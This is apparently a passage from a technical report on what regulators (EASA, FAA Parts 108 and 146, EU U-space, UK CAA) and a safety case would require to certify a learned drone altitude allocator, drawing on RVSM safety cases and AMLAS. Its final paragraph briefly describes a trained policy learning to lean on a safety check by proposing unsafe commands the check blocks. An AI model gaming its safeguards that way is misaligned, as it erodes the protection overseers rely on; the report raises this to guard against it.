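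Researchers have started to turn EASA's objectives into working methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) shows how to derive an AI component's operating conditions from a description of the whole system, and demonstrates this on collision avoidance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine-learning safety arguments to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything, which is very different from many drones interacting over a city.

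### The industry standard and the FAA roadmap

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard, still a draft in 2025, describes how to specify, train, verify and document a model, and is intended to cover ground systems as well as aircraft. The working group chose to begin with supervised learning and with models that stop learning before they enter service. An altitude allocator frozen before service would still fall outside this initial scope because it is not trained by supervised learning.

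An industry standard of this kind is not binding until an authority accepts it as a way to comply with a rule, and it sets no collision target. A developer could follow a good process fully and still produce an allocator that causes too many collisions, so certification needs both process evidence and an estimate of the collision rate.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for how the agency will approach AI, but no requirements for applicants to meet. Its most relevant distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed during use, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and to rely on industry standards where it can. This approach favours a frozen allocator over one that adapts in service, but the roadmap includes no method for showing that either is safe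 and no numerical safety target.

### American rules for drone traffic services

The rule most likely to matter in the United States is Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published the proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), on 7 August 2025. It sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). The legal deadline for issuing the rule is 7 December, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 3 December.

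The part of the proposal that concerns an allocator is a companion rule, Part 146. It covers automated data service providers, which supply services such as strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that these providers would need FAA certification. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) notes that operators could provide the services themselves, but only through the same approval process. An operator therefore could not avoid review by running the allocator on its own servers.

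Whether an allocator would count as one of these services depends on what it does. Assigning heights before take-off fits strategic deconfliction well, but moving drones in flight to keep them apart is separation, which is not among the main services that trade publications describe. Part 146 might still cover it, since CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the part as also covering other entities that support aircraft operations. But the gap that Wing and colleagues identified in July 2025, a month before the proposal came out, may remain.

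Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* reports that the proposal would also require thorough demonstrations of compliance from providers that serve larger and riskier operations, and that long gaps between software updates could trigger FAA inspections. The first requirement would presumably cover providers of any allocator for a busy city. Regular updates make sense for cybersecurity, but after an allocator is retrained, much of the evidence for it no longer applies. An operator could avoid this problem by updating the surrounding software without changing the policy's weights.

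The proposal would also affect which aircraft an allocator has to plan for. Drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but Ryan lists exceptions, including flights over the most densely populated areas. A drone over a city centre might therefore have to give way to a helicopter that the traffic service cannot detect electronically. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

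Flying also reports that the proposal would prohibit flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. This would remove the worst case in the debris calculations, where one collision could hit dozens of people.

Commercial UAV News describes Part 108 as performance-based, meaning operators must show that they achieve a safety outcome but may choose how. The FAA's summary of the proposal uses the same term but does not state an acceptable number of collisions per flight hour, the figure an allocator's developer would most need.

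### Traffic services in Europe and Britain

EU Regulation 2021/664 has set binding rules for drone traffic services since January 2023 in airspace that a member state designates as U-space. Providers need a certificate and must offer identification, information on airspace restrictions, flight authorisation and traffic information. States can also require weather information and conformance monitoring.

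An allocator that assigns heights before take-off could form part of flight authorisation, in which the provider checks a request against flights it has already approved. Under the regulation, the provider handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. This would limit a learned policy's ability to move an earlier flight to another layer to make room for a later one, even if the change made the traffic safer overall. The regulation does not list separation in flight as a service, so BUBBLES, whose software advised pilots to climb or descend, went beyond what the regulation provides for.

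The regulation sets no collision target either. Each state assesses the risks of its own U-space airspace and sets performance requirements for the services there, so the same allocator could have to meet different requirements in two cities.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) opened a consultation on UTM architecture and rules in June 2026. The announcement, sUAS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation* (2026), describes the documents, which are not binding, as the CAA's "initial thoughts" and the first public indication of its approach. The CAA asked providers of UTM services for their views, so the consultation covers ground-based allocators, and their developers had a chance to influence how the authority would treat them.

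| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Would it reach a ground-based allocator? | Collision target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft after consultation | No | Yes, as guidance, including for reinforcement learning | None announced |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not yet | Only after EASA adds reinforcement learning and U-space | None announced |
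| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Only if an authority adopts it | Ground systems yes, reinforcement learning not at first | None |
| FAA AI roadmap | Published in 2024 | No | Only as general principles | None |
| Parts 108 and 146 | Final rule under review | Not yet | Before take-off probably, in flight unclear | None announced |
| EU U-space regulation | In force | Yes | Before take-off yes, separation in flight no | None, but states set local requirements |
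| UK UTM consultation | Early proposals | No | Within its subject | None announced |

### Proposing a means of compliance

When a rule states an outcome but no method, the applicant can propose the method. In the United States this is called an "acceptable means of compliance", which the FAA defines as "one method, but not the only method" of meeting a requirement. *Survey of Methods for Assessing Safety Compliance of sUAS BVLOS Operations* (Kuo, Xue and Lee, 2024) explains that the applicant describes the flight tests and analysis it will use and how it will collect the data. NASA's collision risk model for planned volumes is an attempt to supply such a method for strategic deconfliction. The developer of an altitude allocator could propose its own method, but would have to persuade the FAA to accept both the calculation and the target level of safety.

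The process begins with a list of hazards, and the existing lists fit an allocator poorly. Kuo and colleagues compiled one for small drones from government accident reports, covering loss of control, departure from the plan, lost communication, lost navigation, failure to avoid another aircraft and rogue drones. In nearly every entry, the drone or its pilot is at fault. No entry describes a working drone that correctly follows a bad instruction from the traffic service, which is the allocator's most characteristic failure. The accident reports could hardly have included it, since no such service was directing the drones.

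Kuo and colleagues do point out a related danger. If a drone in trouble lands immediately or diverts to a safe site and nobody notices, this emergency procedure can itself increase the chance of a collision. An allocator might send other drones into the layers the diverting drone is about to cross. The developer would have to add both hazards to the list and estimate how often each would lead to a collision.

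## What would a safety case for a learned allocator have to show?

A safety case includes a list of hazards and an estimated collision rate. Lapie, Beaulieu and colleagues (2008), in *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, set out the full case for introducing RVSM over Africa and the Indian Ocean, using the collision risk that Moek and Smeltink calculated. They state that meeting the collision target is not enough to show that RVSM is safe.

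A safety case for a learned allocator would need most of the same parts as the one for RVSM, plus claims specific to the learned policy. The developer could argue that drones are kept safely separated by the policy itself or by a simple check that can block its commands. The check would be much easier to defend, but the policy would still determine how crowded each layer becomes.

### What an RVSM safety case contains

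The African case divides its overall claim, "AFI RVSM will be safe in operational service", into four arguments:

1. The safety requirements are complete and correct.
2. The design meets them.
3. Each state puts the design into practice safely.
4. The switch from 2,000 ft to 1,000 ft spacing is safe.

Each argument needs direct evidence, such as the collision risk estimate, and backing evidence, which gives reasons to trust the direct evidence. As backing evidence, for example, the analysts tested some of their software by writing two versions and comparing them.

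The table lists the main parts of the case and what might correspond to them for an allocator.

| Part | African RVSM case | Possible counterpart for an allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Two collision targets, and no increase in serious incidents caused by air traffic management | Separate targets for collisions between drones and with crewed aircraft |
| Functional hazard assessment | 28 hazards in normal operation and 20 during the switch-over | The same exercise, including wrong instructions and lost data |
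| Collision risk assessment | Technical and total vertical risk | Collisions per flight hour in traffic that the allocator controls |
| Aircraft approval | Only approved aircraft and state aircraft may cruise at RVSM levels | Minimum standards for height-keeping, positioning and communications |
| Switch-over plan | Covers 24 hours before and after a change on a date with little traffic | A plan for starting, stopping and falling back to fixed layers |
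| Monitoring | Height-keeping, errors, traffic, collision avoidance alerts and unapproved aircraft | The same, plus the allocator's commands |

In a functional hazard assessment, experts list what could go wrong, rate how severe and how frequent each hazard would be, and set requirements to reduce the risk. This covers hazards that a collision formula leaves out, such as missing procedures for a radio failure. In the assessment that Lapie and colleagues discuss, the experts still rated one hazard as critical after the planned measures: a pilot departing from a clearance where controllers have no surveillance. Lapie and colleagues say the experts may have overestimated how likely this was.

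A safety case can contain all these parts even when the estimated risk exceeds its target. Lapie and colleagues report a total risk of 15 × 10⁻⁹ against a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹. They planned to reduce it through measures such as refresher training, seminars and media exposure, and expected a third risk assessment before the start date. Yet they list no outstanding safety issues and conclude that RVSM will be safe, provided states carry out their national safety plans. The panel that reviewed those plans could not check whether states were carrying them out.

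*The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, a critique of the European safety case, argues that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, had too little data to show with statistical confidence that it met its target, even after about two years of RVSM flights. According to the critique, the case therefore needed other arguments but didn't contain them. The developer of a learned allocator would face the same problem, with a looser target but far less operating history.

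### Why collision avoidance gets no credit

The African incident data showed that airborne collision avoidance equipment had played a major role in preventing collisions, but Lapie and colleagues followed ICAO's policy and gave it no credit in their risk estimate. If they had assumed that it prevented four out of five collisions, the estimated total risk would have fallen from 15 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹ and met the target, even though controllers and pilots were making just as many mistakes. Leaving the equipment out keeps the estimate focused on whether separation works and reserves the last layer of protection for failures that nobody predicted.

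The African case does count harm from collision-avoidance equipment. An older version of TCAS assumed 2,000 ft spacing and could produce many false alerts where levels were 1,000 ft apart. A pilot who follows a false alert may leave the assigned level, so the analysts included such deviations in the total risk. An allocator's developer should check for the same mismatch. If a drone's avoidance system treats vertical distances under 50 m as dangerous, drones in layers 32 m apart could set off alerts whenever one passes above another.

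Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, calls the European version of this policy wrong. The policy required the air traffic system to meet its safety target without counting the benefit of safety nets, even Short Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers on the ground. Brooker argues that the target covers the whole system, including safety nets. After the industry questioned the policy, Eurocontrol later acknowledged in its *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* that the policy needed modifying.

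The reason to keep the convention is stronger for an allocator, at least when the avoidance system is on the drone. The allocator influences how often drones need to take avoiding action, and the avoidance system may use the same satellite positions as the allocator. A developer who counted the avoidance system towards the safety target would have to show that it works in the situations that the allocator gets wrong.

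### Estimating the risk again every year

After RVSM begins, regional monitoring agencies repeat the risk estimate, usually once a year. The African programme also planned follow-up safety cases after 6, 12 and 18 months. Eurocontrol's *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (2004) was likewise meant to show that European operations still met the criteria in the original safety case.

The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency estimates how often aircraft are near one another from four weeks of traffic in December. It then collects a full year of reports on large height deviations and calculates the operational risk, which comes from aircraft at a wrong level or crossing levels without clearance:

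operational risk = Σ (minutes at a wrong level × risk per minute) + Σ (levels crossed × risk per crossing)

The risks per minute and per crossing are higher where traffic is denser, and the agency calculates them separately for traffic in the same and opposite directions. The table gives the results for three years, with risks in fatal accidents per billion flight hours. In these units, the target for total risk is 5.

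| Year | Flight hours | Height deviations | Total duration | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.18 million | 65 | 48 minutes | 0.101 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| 2024 | 1.25 million | 71 | 37 minutes | 0.084 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2025 | 1.35 million | 123 | 102 minutes | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.24 |

The region met its target every year, and mistakes accounted for more than 90% of the risk. But a few events can change the estimate considerably. In 2023, one control centre told the next that an aircraft was at flight level 310 when it was at 330. The error lasted 13 minutes and made up almost half of that year's operational risk. About five more like it would have raised the region's risk to the target level.

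Operational risk rose about 2.6-fold between the Australian agency's 2024 and 2025 estimates. The agency had corrected how it counts levels crossed, so the two estimates are not fully comparable. The correction does not explain why the total duration of deviations almost tripled. More frequent mistakes or more complete reporting could explain that increase. The agency uses reports per flight hour to measure how willing people are to report.

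Monitoring can also show where mistakes happen. In each of the two riskiest Australian events of 2025, an aircraft spent about eight minutes in a control centre's airspace before the centre knew about it. Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, warned operators and controllers about errors at airspace boundaries in *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025). Drone traffic would have similar boundaries wherever one company's allocator hands a drone over to another's.

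An allocator would be easier to monitor in one respect, because software can log every command and reported position without relying on anyone to file a report. The logs would not reveal errors in the reported positions, however. If a drone reports its assigned height of 70 m but flies at 85 m, the log will look correct, so the operator needs to measure height independently on at least a sample of flights.

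### A method for learned components

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for structuring the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if a requirement isn't met. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, a companion process with eight stages that covers the whole system in its environment. An allocator would need both, because its safety also depends on the drones, the tracking service and other operators.

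AMLAS was a poor fit for reinforcement learning because it relies on fixed datasets, while a reinforcement learning policy generates its own data as it trains. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* replaces those datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the policy. This guards against a policy that performs well only on the tests its developers had in mind.

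The paper's wheeled-vehicle example illustrates why the separation matters. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 more from positions close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
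| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed with random starts but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the paper advises revising the plans. For an allocator, a verification team could likewise start simulations with one layer nearly full, or with several drones about to descend to the same street.

The example is a better guide to organising evidence than to judging it. The random-start success rate of 60.8% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time spent in them on each mission, but the tests report an average, which can be below 20 steps even if many missions exceed 20. The vehicle may also collide on one mission in ten. Following the same stages for an allocator would not by itself produce evidence about a rate of 10⁻⁷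 per flight hour.

### The argument for an allocator

Suppose a company wants a frozen policy to assign drones to layers over one district. To show that collisions will stay below the target, it would need to support seven claims:

1. The authority has accepted a target that states its unit and the accidents it covers.
2. The allocator works only within stated operating conditions.
3. The company has measured how often drones meet under this version of the policy.
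4. Wrong allocations are no more frequent than a stated rate.
5. The risk stays acceptable when data are lost or other companies' drones share the airspace.
6. The argument does not depend on collision avoidance.
7. The company will notice if any of these claims stops being true, and will control changes to the policy.

A safety case would start with the target level of safety because the evidence for its other claims depends on it. A developer could propose 10⁻⁷ collisions between drones per flight hour, counting each collision once, with separate limits for crewed aircraft and for the busiest hour. The evidence for this target would be the authority's written agreement and its reasons for accepting that risk. No authority has yet announced such a figure for an allocator.

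The operating conditions, or envelope, should include the highest number of drones in each layer and each part of the district, the strongest wind, the types of drone and the oldest position data the allocator may use. Tests at and just beyond each limit would support the claim. The company would also have to show that the system detects when it is about to leave the envelope and can fall back to a safe arrangement, such as fixed layers.

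That fallback should have its own hazard assessment. The African case applies its collision targets only to settled operation and assesses the hazards of the switch-over separately, which is reasonable for a change that happens once. An allocator might start and stop several times a day, moving many drones between layers each time, so its hourly collision rate has to include those transitions. The Delft study of assigning directions to layers did not test switching between arrangements while drones were flying.

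For exposure, the company needs the number of encounters per flight hour under the exact policy that will fly, broken down by type, such as overtaking, crossing and changing layer. It would have to measure these rates across the full range of expected demand, because an average would hide the rush-hour peaks. Simulation can supply the rates, but the company needs flight data to check them. The published tests of altitude policies measure conflicts and losses of separation in simulated traffic, with no flight data for comparison.

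The most useful number to measure is probably the rate of wrong allocations, meaning those that cause a loss of separation that a simple reference rule, given the same data, would have avoided. If one in 100 wrong allocations would end in a collision, the 10⁻⁷ target allows one wrong allocation every 100,000 flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit takes 300,000 flight hours without a wrong allocation, which 100 drones in constant use would accumulate in 125 days. Testing for collisions directly would take 100 times as long.

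To use this shortcut, the company needs evidence for the figure of one in 100, which depends on how accurately the drones hold their heights and how they approach each other. The definition leaves out losses of separation that neither the policy nor the reference rule could have avoided, so the company must estimate those separately and add them to the risk. None of the altitude studies counted wrong allocations in this way, although replaying their simulations with a reference rule would probably provide the count.

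To support the claim about lost data, the company would test the allocator with frozen position feeds, wrong pressure settings and lost satellite signals that affect many drones at once. The tests should continue until every drone has landed or returned to normal service, because an emergency landing takes a drone through other layers. Bragg and Habli's *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* includes fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring in its proposed safety argument. The published tests of altitude policies describe no sensing errors, so they do not support this claim.

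Mixed fleets make testing an ongoing task. If five companies share a city, each new version of one company's policy needs testing with the other four. Monthly retraining by all five would require 240 pairwise tests a year, plus any tests of three or more policies together. The companies would also have to give a trusted tester access to their policies. Sharifi and colleagues' experiment with two delivery fleets is a useful start, but its policies controlled only speed, not altitude.

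Showing independence from collision avoidance is easier. The company can run the entire traffic simulation with avoidance equipment switched off and use that collision rate in the safety case. It should then switch the equipment on and count any new conflicts caused by drones leaving their layers. It must also show which sensors, data links and power supplies the allocator and the avoidance equipment share. Dependence on another safety function is a realistic concern, because the Delft policy trained with a conflict-resolution method did worse than a fixed order of directions once the researchers switched that method off.

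The company should state in advance, as part of the monitoring claim, what would make it suspend the allocator, because a threshold set after the events would be much less convincing. With 100 drones always in the air, a month has about 72,000 flight hours. If wrong allocations occur independently at a rate of one per 100,000 hours, the chance of four or more in a month is less than 1%. The company could therefore agree to suspend the allocator after the fourth wrong allocation in a month.

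The number of losses of separation would be a weak basis for monitoring on its own. CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, argues in *Air Navigation Safety Performance A Drive to Move Beyond Compliance Metrics* (2026) that such measures are becoming less able to show that risk is acceptable. An allocator could reduce the number of losses while bringing drones closer together in those that remain, so the company should also record distances, closing speeds and how long drones spend near each other.

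To control changes, the company must prove that the network weights in service are the ones it tested. The safety case should also list changes that would invalidate particular evidence even without retraining, including a new type of drone, a new delivery hub or a competitor's new policy.

### Putting a check between the policy and the drone

So far, the argument relies on the learned policy to keep drones apart. A developer could instead send each command through a small program that blocks unsafe level changes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* calls this general approach post-shielding, in which a predefined safe action overrides the policy's choice. The paper suggests it as a possible remedy for the vehicle but does not test it.

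For an allocator, the check could work as follows:

1. The policy proposes a level change.
2. The check calculates where the drone and its neighbours could be during the change, allowing for position errors and delays.
3. If any pair could come closer than the separation minimum, or if data are missing or too old, the check blocks the change.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the airspace until the change is complete, so that no other drone can get permission to enter.

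Processing requests one at a time prevents two drones from moving into the same gap. Companies that share airspace would need a common reservation system to get this protection.

Blocking a change is safe only if the drone can safely stay where it is. A drone that stays in its layer may still catch up with a slower one, so the check must also preserve a fallback, such as enough room for each drone to brake and hover. If every drone starts with a safe fallback, and the check permits only actions that leave every drone with one, then every drone will always have one, however badly the policy behaves. This argument is much easier to verify than the behaviour of a neural network, but it assumes that position errors and braking distances stay within their stated limits. Fixed-wing drones would need a different fallback because they cannot hover.

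The proof also depends on the engineers writing down the right property. In the vehicle example, the paper uses state 2 for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but its formulas require state 2 on at least 60% of missions and state 3 on at most 10%. Read literally, they would require the vehicle to crash on most missions. The reported results follow the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but the same slip in a real specification could lead engineers to prove the wrong property.

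### How reliable the check has to be

Verified logic can still fail to prevent a collision if its inputs are wrong. If one wrongly permitted change in 100 would end in a collision, the highest acceptable chance that the check misses an unsafe proposal is

target / (unsafe proposals per flight hour × 0.01).

If the policy makes one unsafe proposal every ten flight hours, the check can miss one in 10,000 of them and still meet a target of 10⁻⁷. To make the argument independent of the policy, the developer would have to assume that every proposal is unsafe. At the 65 or so climbs per hour in Murthy and colleagues' simulations, the check could then miss only about one in 6.5 million. Position data would have to be extremely reliable to support that figure. The developer would therefore probably still need to measure an upper limit on the rate of unsafe proposals, but these are common enough to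 count.

A simple check can also block many harmless level changes. Suppose drones fly at 10 m/s in three layers 32 m apart and climb at 3 m/s. A climb to the next layer takes about 11 seconds, during which an oncoming drone could get 220 m closer. With a separation minimum of 50 m, a check that ignores headings must therefore block the climb if any drone in the new layer is within 270 m. If drones are spread at random, this check would block half of all level changes at 9 drones per square kilometre and 86% at 26, the lowest and highest densities that Ribeiro and colleagues tested.

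A check that used each drone's heading and planned route would allow more changes, but it would depend on more data and assumptions and be harder to verify. The developer has to balance the added capacity against the simplicity of the check. The developer should also test the allocator with the check switched on, because frequent blocking may produce very different traffic.

| | Policy carries the separation claim | Check carries the separation claim |
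|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Very large tests of the learned policy | Proof of the check, plus limits on data errors and unsafe proposals |
| After retraining | Most evidence about separation needs replacing | The proof remains valid, but the developer must measure traffic and proposals again |
| Cost in normal operation | No changes blocked | Blocked changes, waiting and longer flights |
| Main weakness | Rare mistakes that tests miss | Wrong inputs, crowding and drones that cannot proceed |

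### What the check cannot cover

The policy still determines where traffic builds up. It could send half the drones in a district to one layer through level changes that are each safe on their own. The drones there would meet more often and depend more on braking, accurate positions and the check itself. A cap on the number of drones in each part of each layer would limit crowding, and a simple program could enforce it. The safety case would need separate evidence for the cap, because a drone refused entry has to stay somewhere else.

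Hand-written rules can also create crowding. The final check in the Delft study put all missing directions of travel into the last layer, which could crowd that layer. A check can therefore enforce one requirement correctly and still make the overall traffic pattern worse.

Blocking commands also doesn't help when the policy fails to propose a change that a drone needs. A drone with a low battery may wait above its landing site while the layer below stays busy. A safe rule can rely heavily on waiting, as with Murthy and colleagues' round-robin rule, under which drones hovered for an average of 93 seconds. The safety case should therefore show that there is a limit on how long a drone may wait, and that the drone has a protected route to the ground before its battery runs low.

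Finally, the policy may learn to rely on the check. If training penalises losses of separation but not blocked commands, it does not discourage unsafe proposals that the check will stop. The developer could penalise those proposals in training and report their rate for each version of the policy. A rise in that rate after retraining would show that the new policy depends more on the check, even if losses of separation had not increased.
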